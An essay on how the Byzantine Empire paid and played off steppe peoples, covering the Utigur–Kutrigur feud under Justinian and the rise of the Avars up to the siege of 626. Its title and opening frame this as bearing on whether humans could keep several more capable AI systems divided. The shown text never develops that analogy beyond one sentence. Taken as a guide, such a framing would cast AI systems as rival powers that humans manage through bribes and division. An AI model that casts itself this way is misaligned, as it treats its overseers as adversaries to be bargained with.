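# How Byzantium paid steppe peoples and set them against each other, and whether humans could do the same with AI systems

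## The empire, the steppe and what the emperor had to offer

The Byzantine Empire was the eastern half of the Roman Empire, and it outlasted the western half by almost a thousand years. Its emperors ruled from Constantinople, now Istanbul, until the Ottoman Turks took the city in 1453. The western end of the Eurasian steppe, a belt of grassland running from Manchuria to Hungary, lay north of the Danube and the Black Sea. One people of mounted archers after another came from the steppe, and for some six centuries emperors sent them gold, silk and titles. Some payments bought peace, and others bought a war between two neighbours, either of whom might otherwise have attacked the empire. Setting neighbours against each other in this way is usually called "divide and rule". Some people who worry about AI systems more capable than their makers have asked whether a weaker party could likewise stay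 safe by keeping several stronger ones divided.

### A rich state with a small army

Farmland supplied 80 to 95 per cent of the empire's revenue and trade the rest, according to an estimate reported in *Byzantine Economic Growth* (Lambert 2021). Perhaps half of the economy ran without cash, but taxpayers usually had to pay the land tax in coin, which replenished the treasury's gold each year.

The coin was the solidus, later called the nomisma, struck at 72 to the Roman pound (about a third of a kilogram). According to World History Encyclopedia's *Byzantine Coinage*, it held about 4.4 grams of gold and remained the standard for some 700 years. Cosmas Indicopleustes, a sixth-century merchant turned monk, boasted that people accepted it from one end of the earth to the other. *The Dollar of the Middle Ages* (1951) quotes this line at the start.

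Some very poor men earned three solidi a year, according to *Production and Prosperity in the Theodosian Period* (2014), which also puts the cost of a soldier's food at about four solidi a year. Lambert cites an estimate of six solidi for the average yearly income, so a pound of gold was worth about twelve years of that income.

The Huns, the steppe people who dominated the Danube in the fifth century, received 350 pounds of gold a year under a treaty of 422. By 447 their king Attila had pushed this to 2,100 pounds, with another 6,000 due at once in arrears. The annual payment set in 422 would have fed about 6,300 soldiers for a year, and that of 447 nearly 38,000, not counting weapons or clothes. Yet if revenue in Attila's day was anything like the five million solidi a year that the encyclopedia article *Byzantine economy* gives for the early sixth century, the larger annual payment was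 only about 3 per cent of it. An emperor could find that much gold more easily than he could find a second army.

Milanovic puts the empire's population at 12 to 18 million in the tenth and eleventh centuries, when it was at the peak of its power. The historian George Theotokis estimates that field armies in that period normally numbered fewer than 10,000 men and reached 30,000 only for special campaigns. Haldon (1997), in *The Organisation and Support of an Expeditionary Force*, allows that emperors may have led as many as 50,000, though he treats such figures as exceptions and notes that historians disagree about them. Armies were among the state's largest expenses, and they moved slowly. Haldon doubts that infantry often covered more than twelve to fourteen miles in a day, so troops on the Euphrates were many weeks from the Danube.

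The empire's troops were often on the Euphrates, because its most dangerous enemies were usually in the east: the Persians until the 620s, then the Arabs, and from the mid-eleventh century the Seljuk Turks. Theotokis considers war on more than one front almost inconceivable for a state with the empire's resources, so the northern frontier tended to get whatever could be spared from the east.

Constantinople's walls could protect the city for a while. When the Rus, a river-trading people from the forests north of the steppe, appeared outside them in 860, they failed to get in and plundered the suburbs instead. But the walls didn't protect the farms of Thrace, which paid the taxes. Lambert mentions that the state often exempted ravaged farmland from tax for thirty years after an attack, so one bad summer could cost the treasury a generation of revenue from that land. A few hundred pounds of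 gold to a chief beyond the Danube looks cheap by comparison. Byzantine military writing also favored caution. In his manual of about 900, the emperor Leo VI told generals not to risk an army without dire need or the prospect of great gain.

According to the French historian Charles Diehl, a shortage of money in Justinian's later years forced cuts in the army, and the lack of soldiers then made it necessary to spend more on buying off enemies. Vasiliev's history of the empire, on the site Ellopos, repeats this account. Justinian had started rich. Procopius, the main historian of his reign, put the reserve left by the emperor Anastasius in 518 at 320,000 pounds of gold, though Vasiliev suspects some exaggeration.

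### What a steppe chief needed

Steppe peoples lived off horses, sheep and cattle, and moved with the seasons to find water and fodder. *The Pechenegs* (Paroń, 2021), a history of one of these peoples, describes how easily they could go hungry. By the end of winter the stores had run out, the animals gave hardly any milk, and ice over the grass could kill a herd. A community that lost its animals faced hunger for the whole next year. Hunting and a little farming helped, but not enough. Herders could work leather, felt and iron, but most fine goods had to come from outside.

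Trade with farmers was the obvious remedy, but the herders bargained from a weak position. They had little to sell except livestock, above all horses, and they often wanted the exchange more than the other side did. Selling too many animals could also ruin a herd. In the nineteenth century Russian officials and merchants persuaded Kazakh herders to sell too many, and the herds could not recover. Paroń argues that the threat of violence made up for this weakness, because a farming state that feared a raid would trade on terms it would otherwise have refused, or would simply pay.

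Steppe leaders also had a political need for goods, separate from the herders' need for food. A steppe power was usually a confederation of tribes under one leader, who kept his followers by giving them things. The historian Georgios Kardaras, in *Nomadic courts as reflection of imperial ideology (Huns, Avars, Western Turks)*, describes payments from the empires, together with loot, as what held these powers together and gave their rulers standing. Scholars call this a "prestige economy". So the imperial embassy that visited Attila in 448 brought presents for his lieutenants as well, including silk garments and Indian pearls. Confederations could collapse quickly. After Attila died in 453, a lost battle broke up his empire within about two years.

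Scholars still disagree about how much steppe peoples depended on empires for food. Paroń notes that farming communities were scattered across the steppe, and that nomads could get grain from them by trade or by force. He also cites the Xiongnu, nomads on China's northern border, who received only enough grain and wine from China to maintain their ruler's court. If Byzantine payments worked in a similar way, they reached the chief and his circle first, and a herder whose animals had died might see none of the gold and have as much reason to go raiding as before. The emperor was paying for a chief who could restrain his people, so he wanted the chief to be strong, but not too strong.

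### The tools

Contemporaries argued over what to call the money. "Subsidy" implied that the emperor was paying for a service, like an employer, while "tribute" implied that he was the weaker side and owed it to the stronger. "Payment" is the neutral word. Recipients also worried about what accepting would imply. Kardaras notes that the Avars, who reached the western steppe in the 550s, sometimes refused gifts on the grounds that other peoples had accepted them and ended up as subjects of Constantinople.

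An emperor could offer more than gold. *The attitude of Justinian I (527-565) towards the Eurasian nomads*, by Kardaras, shows that Justinian already used many of these tools, though whether they ever formed a deliberate strategy is a separate question. The examples below come from Kardaras's two studies and from Paroń.

- Annual payments went to peoples who kept the peace or guarded a stretch of frontier, as the Antes on the lower Danube agreed to do in 545–546.
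- Gifts to rulers and their envoys could buy a particular service: Boa, queen of the Sabir Huns, received gems, robes and money in 528, and defeated two Hun rulers who sided with Persia.
- Court titles gave a foreign ruler a Roman rank, such as that of patrician, which the emperor Heraclius conferred on Orkhan of the Onogurs in 619.
- Trading rights opened the frontier markets, and refusing them could mean war, as it did after Leo I turned down a request from two of Attila's sons in 466.
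- Baptism tied a ruler to the emperor's church, sometimes at a price: Grod, king of the Crimean Huns, accepted it in 528, destroyed his people's idols and died in the backlash.
- Hostages from ruling families lived at Constantinople, among them Orkhan's nephew Kubrat, who became a Christian there and later ruled as the empire's friend.
- Land inside the frontier went to peoples who would fight for it, such as the Heruls, whom Anastasius settled in Pannonia in 512.
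- Embassies to the people living behind an enemy offered them an alliance against him.

An embassy of this last sort could be deadly for its hosts. In the 440s Theodosius II sent an agent to turn the Akatziri, a subject people who lived in the rear of the Huns, against their rulers. One of their chiefs, Kouridachus, revealed the plot, and in 445 the Huns sent an expedition to punish the tribes involved. Kouridachus kept his position, but Attila's eldest son became master of all the rest, which tightened the Huns' hold on the Akatziri.

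### Who held the western steppe

The emperor's choice of partners depended on which powers were on the steppe at the time. The table lists the main ones between about 550 and 1240. The dates are often approximate, and those before the eleventh century largely follow Paroń.

| Years | Main power | How its hold ended |
|---|---|---|
| Before 558 | Kutrigurs west of the Don, Utigurs east of it | The Avars subdued both |
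| 558–567 | Avars | They moved west to the Carpathian Basin under pressure from the Turks |
| 567 to about 630 | Western Turks | Civil wars and Chinese attacks broke their power |
| About 635–660 | Great Bulgaria, under Kubrat | His sons divided it and the Khazars overran it; one son led his followers to the Danube |
| About 660–890s | Khazars, with the Magyars in the west from the 830s | The Pechenegs drove the Magyars out and took the western grasslands |
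| 890s–1040s | Pechenegs | The Uzes defeated them, and many crossed the Danube in 1046–1047 |
| 1040s–1060s | Uzes | The Cumans displaced them |
| 1060s–1230s | Cumans, also called Kipchaks | The Mongols conquered them between 1236 and 1240 |

Several of these peoples arrived while fleeing a stronger one. The Avars were fleeing the Turks, and the Pechenegs who crossed the Danube were fleeing the Uzes. So an emperor with good information could often find a people further east who had a quarrel with the empire's nearest neighbour. He could not control when the next people would arrive, or in what numbers.

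The long Khazar period was different. Paroń finds no serious upheaval on the western steppe from the middle of the seventh century to the end of the ninth, apart from the fairly peaceful arrival of the Magyars. Emperors often allied with the Khazars, though not always happily, and two, Justinian II and Constantine V, married Khazar princesses. A single stable power on the steppe could suit Constantinople well, at least when it was some distance away and the Arabs were its enemy. By the eleventh century, that distance was gone. Paroń's *Unwanted Refugees* contrasts an earlier time of safe isolation from the steppe with the decades when Pechenegs and Uzes came to live in the Balkans.

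### Who tells the story

Nearly all the surviving evidence comes from the Byzantines, since the steppe peoples, with few exceptions, left no histories of their own. For the sixth century the main sources are Procopius, Agathias (who continued Procopius's history) and Menander the Guardsman, whose reports of embassies survive in fragments. In about 948–952 the emperor Constantine VII wrote a handbook of foreign policy for his son, now known as *De administrando imperio*. Leo the Deacon covers the years 959 to 975. John Skylitzes, a senior judge, wrote a chronicle running from 811 to 1057, and Anna Komnene recounted the career of her father, the emperor Alexios I, in the *Alexiad*.

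Byzantine writers inherited a stock portrait of the nomad as greedy, cruel and faithless, so when one reports that a chief took the gold and broke his word, he may be recording an event or repeating a commonplace. Their numbers need similar care. In the *Secret History*, a hostile account of Justinian, Procopius claims that nomads and Slavs overran the Balkans almost every year and killed or enslaved more than 200,000 people each time. Taken literally, this would mean more than four million victims by the time he wrote.

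Paroń points out that Byzantine historians regarded war as their proper subject. A year in which a payment worked and nobody crossed the Danube gave them little to write about, so the record probably makes the policy look less reliable than it was. Family loyalty could have the opposite effect. Anna Komnene drew on state papers and eyewitnesses to glorify her father, yet hers is the only detailed account of his war with the Pechenegs between 1087 and 1091. A writer with that aim had good reason to credit the emperor's cunning for a quarrel the nomads might have had anyway.

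Muslim geographers provide a partial check, since they took more interest in how steppe peoples lived than in their dealings with Constantinople. Archaeology provides another, though Dumbarton Oaks' *An Uneasy Relation* notes that it does not always agree with the texts. Excavation has cast doubt on whether labels such as "Pechenegs" and "Cumans" correspond to distinct ethnic groups. The Byzantines also used names loosely. The chronicler Theophanes wrote that "Huns" raided Thrace in 562, but Kardaras thinks they were Avars. Qalam's *Byzantium and the Turks* reports that one of two rebel Cuman leaders whom the Mongols captured in 1236–1237 was an Alan, from an Iranian people. Because followers could leave their chiefs, a name in these sources often refers only to the people who were following a certain group of chiefs at the time.

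## Justinian sets the Utigurs against the Kutrigurs, 551–560

In the middle of the sixth century two Hunnic peoples held the grassland north of the Black Sea. The Kutrigurs lived west of the Sea of Azov, within reach of the Danube, and the Utigurs lived to the east, beyond the Don. They spoke the same language, and a legend traced them to two brothers who had divided their father's kingdom. Justinian, who reigned from 527 to 565, paid both. In *De Bellis*, his history of the reign's wars, Procopius complains that the Kutrigurs accepted many gifts every year and went on raiding anyway. The Utigurs gave the Romans no trouble, but he says this was because so many nations lay in between that they had no chance to attack. They were good people to hire because they could reach the Kutrigurs' homes and were unlikely to use any strength they gained from the emperor's gold to attack Thrace.

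### The raid of 551

Later chapters of the same work, *The Wars* (English translation, 1928), describe the first war. It began with a quarrel between the Gepids and the Lombards, two Germanic peoples of the middle Danube. They had agreed a two-year truce after both armies, according to Procopius, panicked and fled before seeing each other. The Gepids expected the Romans to side with the Lombards once the truce ended, so they asked the Kutrigurs for help. Twelve thousand Kutrigurs, with a warrior named Chinialon among their commanders, arrived a year too early. Embarrassed by an army they couldn't yet use, the Gepids persuaded the Kutrigurs to spend the year plundering the empire. Roman troops were guarding the river crossings in Illyricum and Thrace, so the Gepids ferried the Kutrigurs over the Danube from Gepid territory.

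The raiders had plundered nearly the whole region before Justinian acted. His envoys tried to shame the Utigurs by telling them that the Kutrigurs were robbing the Romans every day, although the Romans paid them every year. They accused the Utigurs, who were old friends of the Romans, of sitting by and watching without even getting a share of the loot. The envoys also brought money and reminded the Utigurs how often the emperor had given them money before. The Utigurs agreed at once to attack. Their king, Sandilch, recruited 2,000 Goths who lived nearby, crossed the Don and attacked the Kutrigurs who had stayed at home. The Utigurs won a long battle, killed many Kutrigurs and carried off the women and children as slaves. Roman captives in the Kutrigur camps escaped during the fighting and got home.

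Justinian then sent the general Aratius to tell Chinialon what had happened in his own country and to offer him a large sum to leave. Chinialon took the money and promised that his men would do no more killing or enslaving on the way out. They also agreed that if the Kutrigurs found their homeland lost, they could come back and the emperor would give them land in Thrace, which they would help defend against other invaders. Meanwhile, two thousand survivors of the defeat had crossed the frontier with their families and begged for protection, and Justinian settled them in Thrace. One of their leaders, Sinnion, had fought years earlier under Justinian's general Belisarius against the Vandals of North Africa.

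Justinian had cleared the Balkans by paying both sides and, as far as Procopius relates, without fighting a battle. Procopius gives no figure for either payment.

### Sandilch's complaint

Sandilch was furious when he learned where the refugees had gone. His people had no writing, so his envoys delivered his protest in Constantinople by word of mouth. It opened with a proverb that a wolf might change the colour of its fur but never its character. Shepherds raise dogs to keep wolves off the flock, Sandilch said, and nobody has seen a wolf guarding sheep. Yet the emperor had taken into his house people he couldn't bear even outside his borders. The Utigurs were still scraping by in a barren country, while the people they had beaten for him enjoyed grain, wine cellars, baths and clothes embroidered with gold. Sandilch added that those people had enslaved and flogged thousands of Romans, and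 that the Utigurs had freed the captives.

In their protest, the envoys also predicted that enemies would keep attacking the empire, because even if they lost they could hope to end up better off, and that friends would stop defending it, because they might win and then watch the losers live better than they did. Justinian soothed the envoys with flattery and many gifts and sent them home. Procopius mentions no change in the arrangement.

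Ancient historians usually composed the speeches in their books, and this one is too polished to be a transcript. Ricci (2013), in *The Huns of Justinian*, takes some of it as Procopius's own opinion of the emperor's policy. But the reasoning is good whoever came up with it. Justinian was paying people according to the harm they could do him. Chinialon was already inside the empire with 12,000 men, so he got a large sum and a promise of land. Sandilch was beyond the Don, too far away to harm Thrace, so he got only compliments and presents. Anyone on the steppe who compared the two could see that Justinian gave more to those who threatened him.

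In return for the land, Justinian got settlers who owed him military service and had nowhere else to go. He also had little reason to want the Kutrigurs wiped out, since that would have left the Utigurs alone on that stretch of the steppe. But Sandilch was unlikely to find these points persuasive.

### Zabergan's raid of 559

According to Kardaras, the big nomad raids recorded in Justinian's reign fall between 528 and 551, so the first war seems to have given the Balkans about seven quiet years. But it had not destroyed the Kutrigurs' power. Agathias, in *Historiae*, counts them among the Hunnic tribes still at the height of their fame in 558, when they moved south and camped near the Danube. The river froze that winter, and their leader Zabergan rode across the ice with a huge cavalry force. Marculet (2026), in *Incursiunea hunilor kutriguri in Imperiul Romano Bizantin din martie*, dates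 the start of the raid to early March 559. Zabergan found the border provinces deserted and met no resistance. In Thrace he split his army, sending one part into Greece and another to the Gallipoli peninsula, and himself led perhaps 7,000 horsemen towards Constantinople.

Vasiliev, in *A History of the Byzantine Empire*, describes a panic in which churches in the invaded provinces sent their treasures to the capital or across the Bosporus. Justinian recalled the old general Belisarius, whom he had earlier removed from public life. Belisarius drove the Kutrigurs back from the capital with a hastily gathered force of veterans and hired men.

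In a passage that Ricci quotes, Agathias says that Zabergan's people felt passed over and openly despised, and meant to show that they too could inspire fear and deserved attention. The "too" presumably refers to the Utigurs. Ricci infers that Justinian had stopped the Kutrigurs' yearly payments after 551 and that Zabergan was raiding to get them back. If this is right, Justinian's policy of favouring the Utigurs helped cause the raid by giving the Kutrigurs a grievance and a reason to act on it.

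The raid, eight years after Sandilch's warning, also seems to have been profitable for the Kutrigurs, even though they lost at the walls of the capital. Vasiliev writes that the Romans eventually defeated them at all three points of attack, but this account must be incomplete, since according to Kardaras they withdrew only when the emperor promised them an annual payment. Ricci adds that Justinian also ransomed the prisoners.

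### Two versions of the second appeal

Justinian turned to Sandilch again, and two accounts of what he said survive. In Agathias's account, which Ricci quotes in part, the emperor sent a threatening letter claiming that the Kutrigurs had carried off the gold Sandilch normally received each year. If Sandilch put up with this insult out of fear or laziness, he would lose his pay to the Kutrigurs. The Greek word for this pay is *misthos*, "wages", so Justinian was writing like an employer threatening to dismiss someone. According to Agathias, the threat worked and Sandilch went to war.

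According to Menander's *Historia (continuatio Agathiae)*, Justinian expected the Kutrigurs to come back, so he sent one embassy after another to stir Sandilch up against Zabergan. He promised Sandilch all the money that Zabergan received each year if he destroyed the Kutrigurs. Sandilch wanted to stay on good terms with the Romans, but he refused. He called it unholy to wipe out people who spoke his language, lived in the same kind of tents, wore the same clothes and were his kin, "even if they follow other leaders". He offered instead to take the Kutrigurs' horses, so that they would have nothing to ride on raids against the Romans.

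Both versions may be true. Menander mentions a stream of embassies and several kinds of provocation, so one messenger could have carried the threat and another the offer. Either way, Justinian was treating the money for the two peoples as a single fund that would go to whichever of them was fighting the other. In Menander's version, the reward for destroying Zabergan was the payment that Zabergan had apparently just extorted.

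Kinship clearly set some limit on what Sandilch would do for money, but a loose one. In 551 he had killed many of these same kinsmen and enslaved their families, but in 559 or 560 he refused to wipe them out. Menander reports only the moral reason, but Sandilch may also have had a practical one. The emperor was paying the Utigurs because of the Kutrigurs, and would have had much less use for them once the Kutrigurs were gone. The counteroffer suited Sandilch because it would cripple the Kutrigurs without destroying them, and the Utigurs would keep the horses.

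### Who suffered more

The Utigurs and Kutrigurs kept fighting until, according to Agathias, they had ruined each other. A passage that Kardaras quotes describes the survivors as living in servitude among other peoples, using those peoples' names, and too occupied with their own troubles to think of attacking the Romans. The Avars became their new masters, and Avar envoys later demanded the payments that Constantinople had once made to both peoples.

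Ricci thinks historians have focused too much on the Roman side of these events. Procopius and Agathias dwell on what the Romans suffered and pass quickly over the steppe, partly because Roman suffering made Justinian look bad. In Ricci's view, Roman diplomacy did far more damage to the Kutrigurs and Utigurs than their raids did to the Balkans. Steppe leaders needed the empire's goods to keep their followers, so it was sensible for them to raid or to fight for the emperor, but Justinian's diplomacy made these decisions turn out badly. Sandilch kept his side of the bargain, which should have brought him followers and income, but he ended up with less than the men who attacked the empire and with a war against his neighbours that never stopped. Ricci concludes that the fighting weakened both peoples so much that the Avars could conquer them, and the Avars then became a greater danger to the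 empire than either had been.

It is hard to dispute that the provinces remained Roman despite the raiders' burning and enslaving, while the Kutrigurs and Utigurs both lost their independence. The claim that the feud caused this is weaker. The Kutrigurs recovered from the defeat of 551 well enough to reach Constantinople eight years later, so the second war must have done most of the lasting damage. The evidence for that war's effects comes from Agathias, who introduces the Huns as a people destined to vanish and so had a literary reason to make their end complete. The Avars also subdued the Onogurs and the Sabirs, neither of whom appears in this feud, and they might have beaten the Kutrigurs and Utigurs without it. Vasiliev writes of a terrible economic blow to the Balkan regions of Thrace, Macedonia and Thessaly in 559 alone. Nobody has figures for the losses on either side of the river.

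### The argument over the payments

Many Romans hated the policy. The fiercest attack on it is in Procopius's *The Secret History*, which describes how the payments encouraged raids. Justinian gave the leaders of the Huns enormous sums as a pledge of friendship. They kept the money and then sent some of their fellow leaders to ravage the empire, so that these men could sell him peace as well. Others saw that this worked and joined in, until the barbarians were raiding in rotation all year round. A payment to one chief bound only that chief, so every other chief with a following could demand a payment of his own.

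Many scholars date *The Secret History* to about 550, before either of the wars between the Utigurs and Kutrigurs. If they are right, Procopius described Zabergan's reasoning years in advance. But he is an unreliable witness. In the next chapter, he repeats a story that Justinian's head would disappear while he paced the palace at night, to argue that the emperor was a demon. Goffart (1957), in *Byzantine Policy in the West under Tiberius II and Maurice*, allows for the exaggeration but still finds the charge partly fair, because the empire seldom got as much from its subsidies as it spent on them.

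Other critics waited until Justinian was dead. *The Empress Sophia and East Roman Foreign Policy* (Dagnall, 2024) collects their complaints. Agathias writes that Justinian conquered Africa and Italy when he was young, but in old age tired of vigorous policies and preferred to play his enemies off against one another or coax them away with gifts. John of Ephesus, a church historian who wrote in Syriac, recalls senators and ordinary people grumbling that the emperor was stripping the whole kingdom and giving it to the barbarians. By then such criticism was safe, and even welcome at court, because Justinian's successor wanted the support of people who were fed up with the old policy.

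Menander is more forgiving. He too describes Justinian as having grown feeble and unwarlike, but writes of his dealings with the Avars that he would have destroyed the barbarians by wisdom, if not by war, had he not died first. Dagnall points out that Menander evidently counted this as a victory of sorts, and that elsewhere he readily associated payments to Arab kings with a generous and noble emperor. In Dagnall's reading, educated Romans despised tribute but could see the sense in it when it worked. It had arguably worked against the Kutrigurs. Even Agathias, who thought that playing enemies off against one another was a sign of old age, reports that the Kutrigurs and Utigurs gave up attacking the empire.

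## The Avars: hired in 558, besieging Constantinople in 626

The Avars were working for Justinian when they conquered the Utigurs and Kutrigurs. They had arrived from Central Asia in the 550s and approached the empire through the Alans of the northern Caucasus. According to Menander, the Alan leader told a Roman general about them, the general told Justinian, and Justinian sent for an Avar envoy. Crowds in Constantinople came out to stare at the Avars' long plaited hair. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' text database dates the visit to 558 or 559.

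The envoy, Kandikh, told Justinian that the greatest and most powerful of peoples had arrived and that nobody could beat them. He offered their protection in return for valuable gifts, yearly payments and fertile land. Bollók (2021), in *A Century of Gold*, thinks Menander may have coloured this speech. Menander was writing decades later, when the Avars were ravaging the Balkans, and the demands for yearly payments and land may belong to that time. If Kandikh did ask for land, the court had a warning that the Avars would have to settle somewhere, since they had no home to return to as the Utigurs did when they went back across the Don after fighting for Justinian.

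Justinian gave Kandikh's party gold, silver, clothes, belts and gold-ornamented saddles. He then sent his own envoy, Valentinus, to the Avars with gold-worked cords, couches and silk, and proposed that they attack the Utigurs, the Kutrigurs and the Sabirs. Zabergan's raid explains why he wanted the Kutrigurs attacked. The Utigurs are a more surprising target, since Justinian was urging Sandilch to fight for him at about the same time, and the Sabirs had fought for him in the past.

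Bollók points out that large Roman forces were still committed in Italy, while the Slavs, farming peoples from beyond the lower Danube, kept raiding the Balkans alongside the Kutrigurs. A war among distant nomads would cost Justinian only presents. In the short run the policy worked. The Avars beat all three peoples within about four years, and the Kutrigurs never again attacked Thrace on their own.

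### What the court did not know

The feud between the Utigurs and the Kutrigurs had worn both down, and Justinian may have expected the Avars to exhaust themselves the same way. But his court knew nothing about Bayan, the Avars' khagan (supreme ruler). Bollók describes him as the kind of leader who appeared on the steppe from time to time and led his people to victory after victory through skill, luck and force of character. Bayan grew stronger with each war because he made the losers fight for him in the next one.

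The court also did not know why the Avars had come west. They were fleeing the Turks, who had recently overthrown the previous rulers of the Mongolian steppe and regarded the Avars as runaway subjects. Justinian's officials learned this only in 563, from the envoys of a chief under Turkish rule. A people with secure pasture might have taken the emperor's presents for years and stayed where it was, but the Avars needed to get out of the Turks' reach, and the only ways forward led into the empire or around it.

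By about 562 the Avars had camped near the lower Danube and were asking for land. One of their envoys, Kunimon, secretly warned a Roman commander that they planned to take it by force. Justinian refused to give them the land. He gave the envoys their customary presents and let them buy clothes and weapons, but his officials confiscated the weapons before the envoys crossed the frontier. In 565 his successor, Justin II, refused to keep paying the Avars.

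### From several neighbours to one

Bayan gained land for the Avars by joining the Lombards' war against the Gepids. The two peoples had been fighting on the middle Danube for decades, and Constantinople had repeatedly intervened. According to Livius' *Avars*, a timeline taken from Walter Pohl's history of the Avars, the Gepids beat the Lombards in 566 with Byzantine support, but then kept the city of Sirmium, which they had promised to hand over. That winter the Lombard king, Alboin, won an alliance with Bayan by making large concessions. Like Justinian, he recruited a distant ally. In 567 the allies destroyed the Gepid kingdom, and the Avars moved into its land. In April 568 Alboin led his people to Italy, and the Avars took the Lombards' land too.

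Ten years after Kandikh's visit, Bayan ruled the whole Carpathian Basin, roughly modern Hungary and its surroundings. Beyond the Danube, the Antes were still allies of the empire, many Slavs obeyed nobody, and the Turks were taking over the steppe further east. But Constantinople could no longer use the Utigurs, Kutrigurs, Gepids or Lombards against one another, or against him. This is an example of consolidation, in which one of several rivals absorbs the others, and whoever was playing them off against each other then faces a single stronger neighbour.

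The emperor felt the effects immediately at Sirmium. Its Gepid commander had surrendered the city and the royal treasure to the Romans in return for asylum. Bayan besieged the city and claimed both it and the treasure as the conqueror of the Gepids. He also demanded the yearly payments that Constantinople had once made to the Utigurs and Kutrigurs, arguing that these peoples were now his subjects. He wanted the Romans to hand over the Gepid leader too, whom they might otherwise have sent back one day to start a revolt. When they refused, he sent 10,000 Kutrigurs across the Sava to plunder Dalmatia. According to Menander, Bayan said he was sending men who, "if they happen to be destroyed, shall cause me no pain".

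The sum of the two old payments understated how much the emperor's position had worsened. While there were two peoples to pay, Justinian could threaten to take the money from one and give it to the other, as he did in his letter to Sandilch. Bayan had no rival on the Danube who could replace him. Warriors from several peoples that had spent years killing each other now also served in one army.

Bayan made the change hard to undo. Bollók thinks he probably pushed aside some of the old Gepid and Lombard leaders, moved some communities to new districts, and put relatives or trusted Avars in charge of the larger groups. This would have left fewer discontented chiefs for an emperor to bribe.

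### What the gold did for the khagan

A steppe ruler held his confederation together with gifts. Chiefs who could not match them owed him service in return, above all in war. Taking goods from one follower to give to another would have made enemies, so the ruler had to get his gifts from outside the confederation. Gandila (2018), in *Putting the Danube into Perspective*, calls Byzantine gold the most potent symbol of the khagan's power and his main means of keeping subject peoples loyal.

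Justinian had sent presents directly to Kutrigur leaders. Once the Kutrigurs were Bayan's subjects, his treaty with Constantinople covered them, and their leaders had to look to him for a share of the payments. Constantinople's payments were meant to secure peace on the Danube, but they also helped hold together the coalition that threatened it.

The Avars received much of their payment as goods. Their envoys spent some of the money in the empire before going home, and the government delivered part of it in silver and silk. A silk garment could be worth a pound of gold, as were those a high official's widow gave the church in the later sixth century. Bollók would not be surprised if hundreds of silk garments, which a khagan could hand out one by one, reached the Avars every year.

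This also made the khagan dependent on the emperor, but it did not make him peaceful. His followers expected generosity and victories, and they could leave a ruler who failed for someone else. The danger was greatest when power changed hands, because a khagan's eldest son did not automatically succeed him. Bayan died soon after capturing Sirmium in 582. The son who followed him promptly demanded another 20,000 solidi a year and went to war when the emperor Maurice refused. He may have made the demand more because he needed to prove himself as a new ruler than because of anything Maurice had done.

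### The price of peace

The treaties of the next fifty years raised the payment in steps. The figures below come from Livius and Bollók.

| Treaty | Solidi a year | Pounds of gold | What had just happened | How certain the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 574–575 | 80,000 | 1,111 | The Avars had beaten the future emperor Tiberius II | Both accounts agree |
| 585 | 100,000 | 1,389 | They had taken Singidunum (Belgrade) and other frontier towns | Both accounts agree |
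| 598 | 120,000 | 1,667 | They had invaded Thrace, where plague then struck their army | Both agree on the sum |
| About 604 | 140,000 | 1,944 | The emperor Phocas needed his troops against Persia | Livius marks it as probable |
| 618–619 | 180,000 | 2,500 | Persia had overrun Syria and Palestine | Livius adds a question mark |
| 623 | 200,000 | 2,778 | The khagan had tried to capture the emperor Heraclius | The offer is on record, but coin finds are the only sign that he paid |

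Attila's highest annual payment, 2,100 pounds, was equal to about 151,000 solidi. The Avars passed it only in the last years of the series.

Bollók estimates the total between 574 and 626 at about 6.3 million solidi, or 87,500 pounds of gold. Multiplying each rate in the table by the years it was in force gives nearly the same answer, so this is roughly what the Avars would have received if the emperors had never missed a year. The emperors did sometimes fall behind, since the settlement of 582 included arrears, and open war may have stopped other instalments altogether. But the total also leaves out ransoms, diplomatic presents and loot. Excavators have found fewer than a hundred gold coins from before 626 in securely dated Avar settings, too few to settle the matter, although their distribution over time fits the rising payments.

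The total was large, but it was little more than a quarter of the reserve that, according to Procopius, Anastasius left in 518. If revenue was still at its estimated early sixth-century level of five million solidi a year, 80,000 was 1.6 per cent of it and 200,000 was 4 per cent. But by 623 the Persians had taken some of the empire's richest provinces. Bollók illustrates their value with a much later figure, that Egypt alone supplied 42 per cent of the Ottoman treasury's revenue in 1527–1528. Nobody knows how much income Heraclius had lost, or the true share the payment took, but if he had lost half, 200,000 would have been 8 per cent of what was left.

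The comparison with military spending is just as rough. At the older price of four solidi a year for a soldier's food, 80,000 solidi would have fed 20,000 men for a year and 200,000 would have fed 50,000, not counting pay or weapons. The emperors could afford to pay the Avars, at least until the 610s.

How much peace the Byzantines got for their money varied greatly. After the first treaty, Tiberius used the Avars against Slavs who had been raiding Thrace, and in 578 Byzantine ships carried Bayan's army across the Danube to punish them. A year later Bayan began the three-year siege that won him Sirmium. The treaty of 585 lasted about a year, though the Avars were not solely to blame, because Maurice had locked up their ambassador on the advice of a runaway Avar priest. The Byzantines attacked in 599, a year after the next treaty. After the agreement with Phocas, there is no record of a major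 Avar attack until about 615, apart from some raids in Illyricum in 609–610.

Force worked better than gold when the emperor had an army available. After the Persian war ended in 591, Maurice moved troops to the Balkans. In 599 his general Priscus crossed the Danube, beat the khagan and advanced along the river Tisza into the Avars' own country. By 602, according to the historian Theophylact Simocatta, large numbers of the khagan's people were deserting to the emperor. Military failure was weakening the khagan's control over his followers, even though Constantinople had no rival people to set against him. Then Maurice ordered his army to spend the winter north of the Danube. The soldiers mutinied, made Phocas emperor and killed Maurice, and Persia used the murder as a reason to resume the war. The Balkan army went east, and payments to the Avars rose again.

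### The siege of 626

During the 610s the Avars and Slavs captured Naissus and Serdica, now Niš and Sofia, and besieged Thessalonica for 33 days without success. In June 623 the khagan invited Heraclius to peace talks and tried to seize him. The emperor escaped, but the Avars looted the suburbs of the capital. Heraclius wanted to take his army east against Persia, so he still offered the khagan 200,000 solidi a year. The Avars also held three Byzantine noblemen as hostages, among them the emperor's nephew, whereas in Justinian's time Byzantium had usually been the side that took hostages.

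Three years later the khagan came back. According to the Hellenic Army, an advance force of 30,000 men reached the walls of Constantinople on 29 June 626, and the main assault began a month later. Heraclius was away fighting the Persians, and a Persian army had camped at Chalcedon, across the Bosporus. *Theodore Syncellus and the 626 Siege of Constantinople* (Whitby, 2022) describes how the patrician Bonus organised the defence with the patriarch Sergius, head of the city's church.

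The surviving contemporary accounts of the siege are a sermon, a poem and a chronicle. Two clergymen close to Sergius wrote the sermon and the poem, which give much of the credit to the Virgin Mary. The chronicle probably reproduces a report prepared for Sergius to send to Heraclius. It is the most detailed of the three, but its manuscript has lost two pages covering most of the last few days, so historians have to rely on the sermon for those days.

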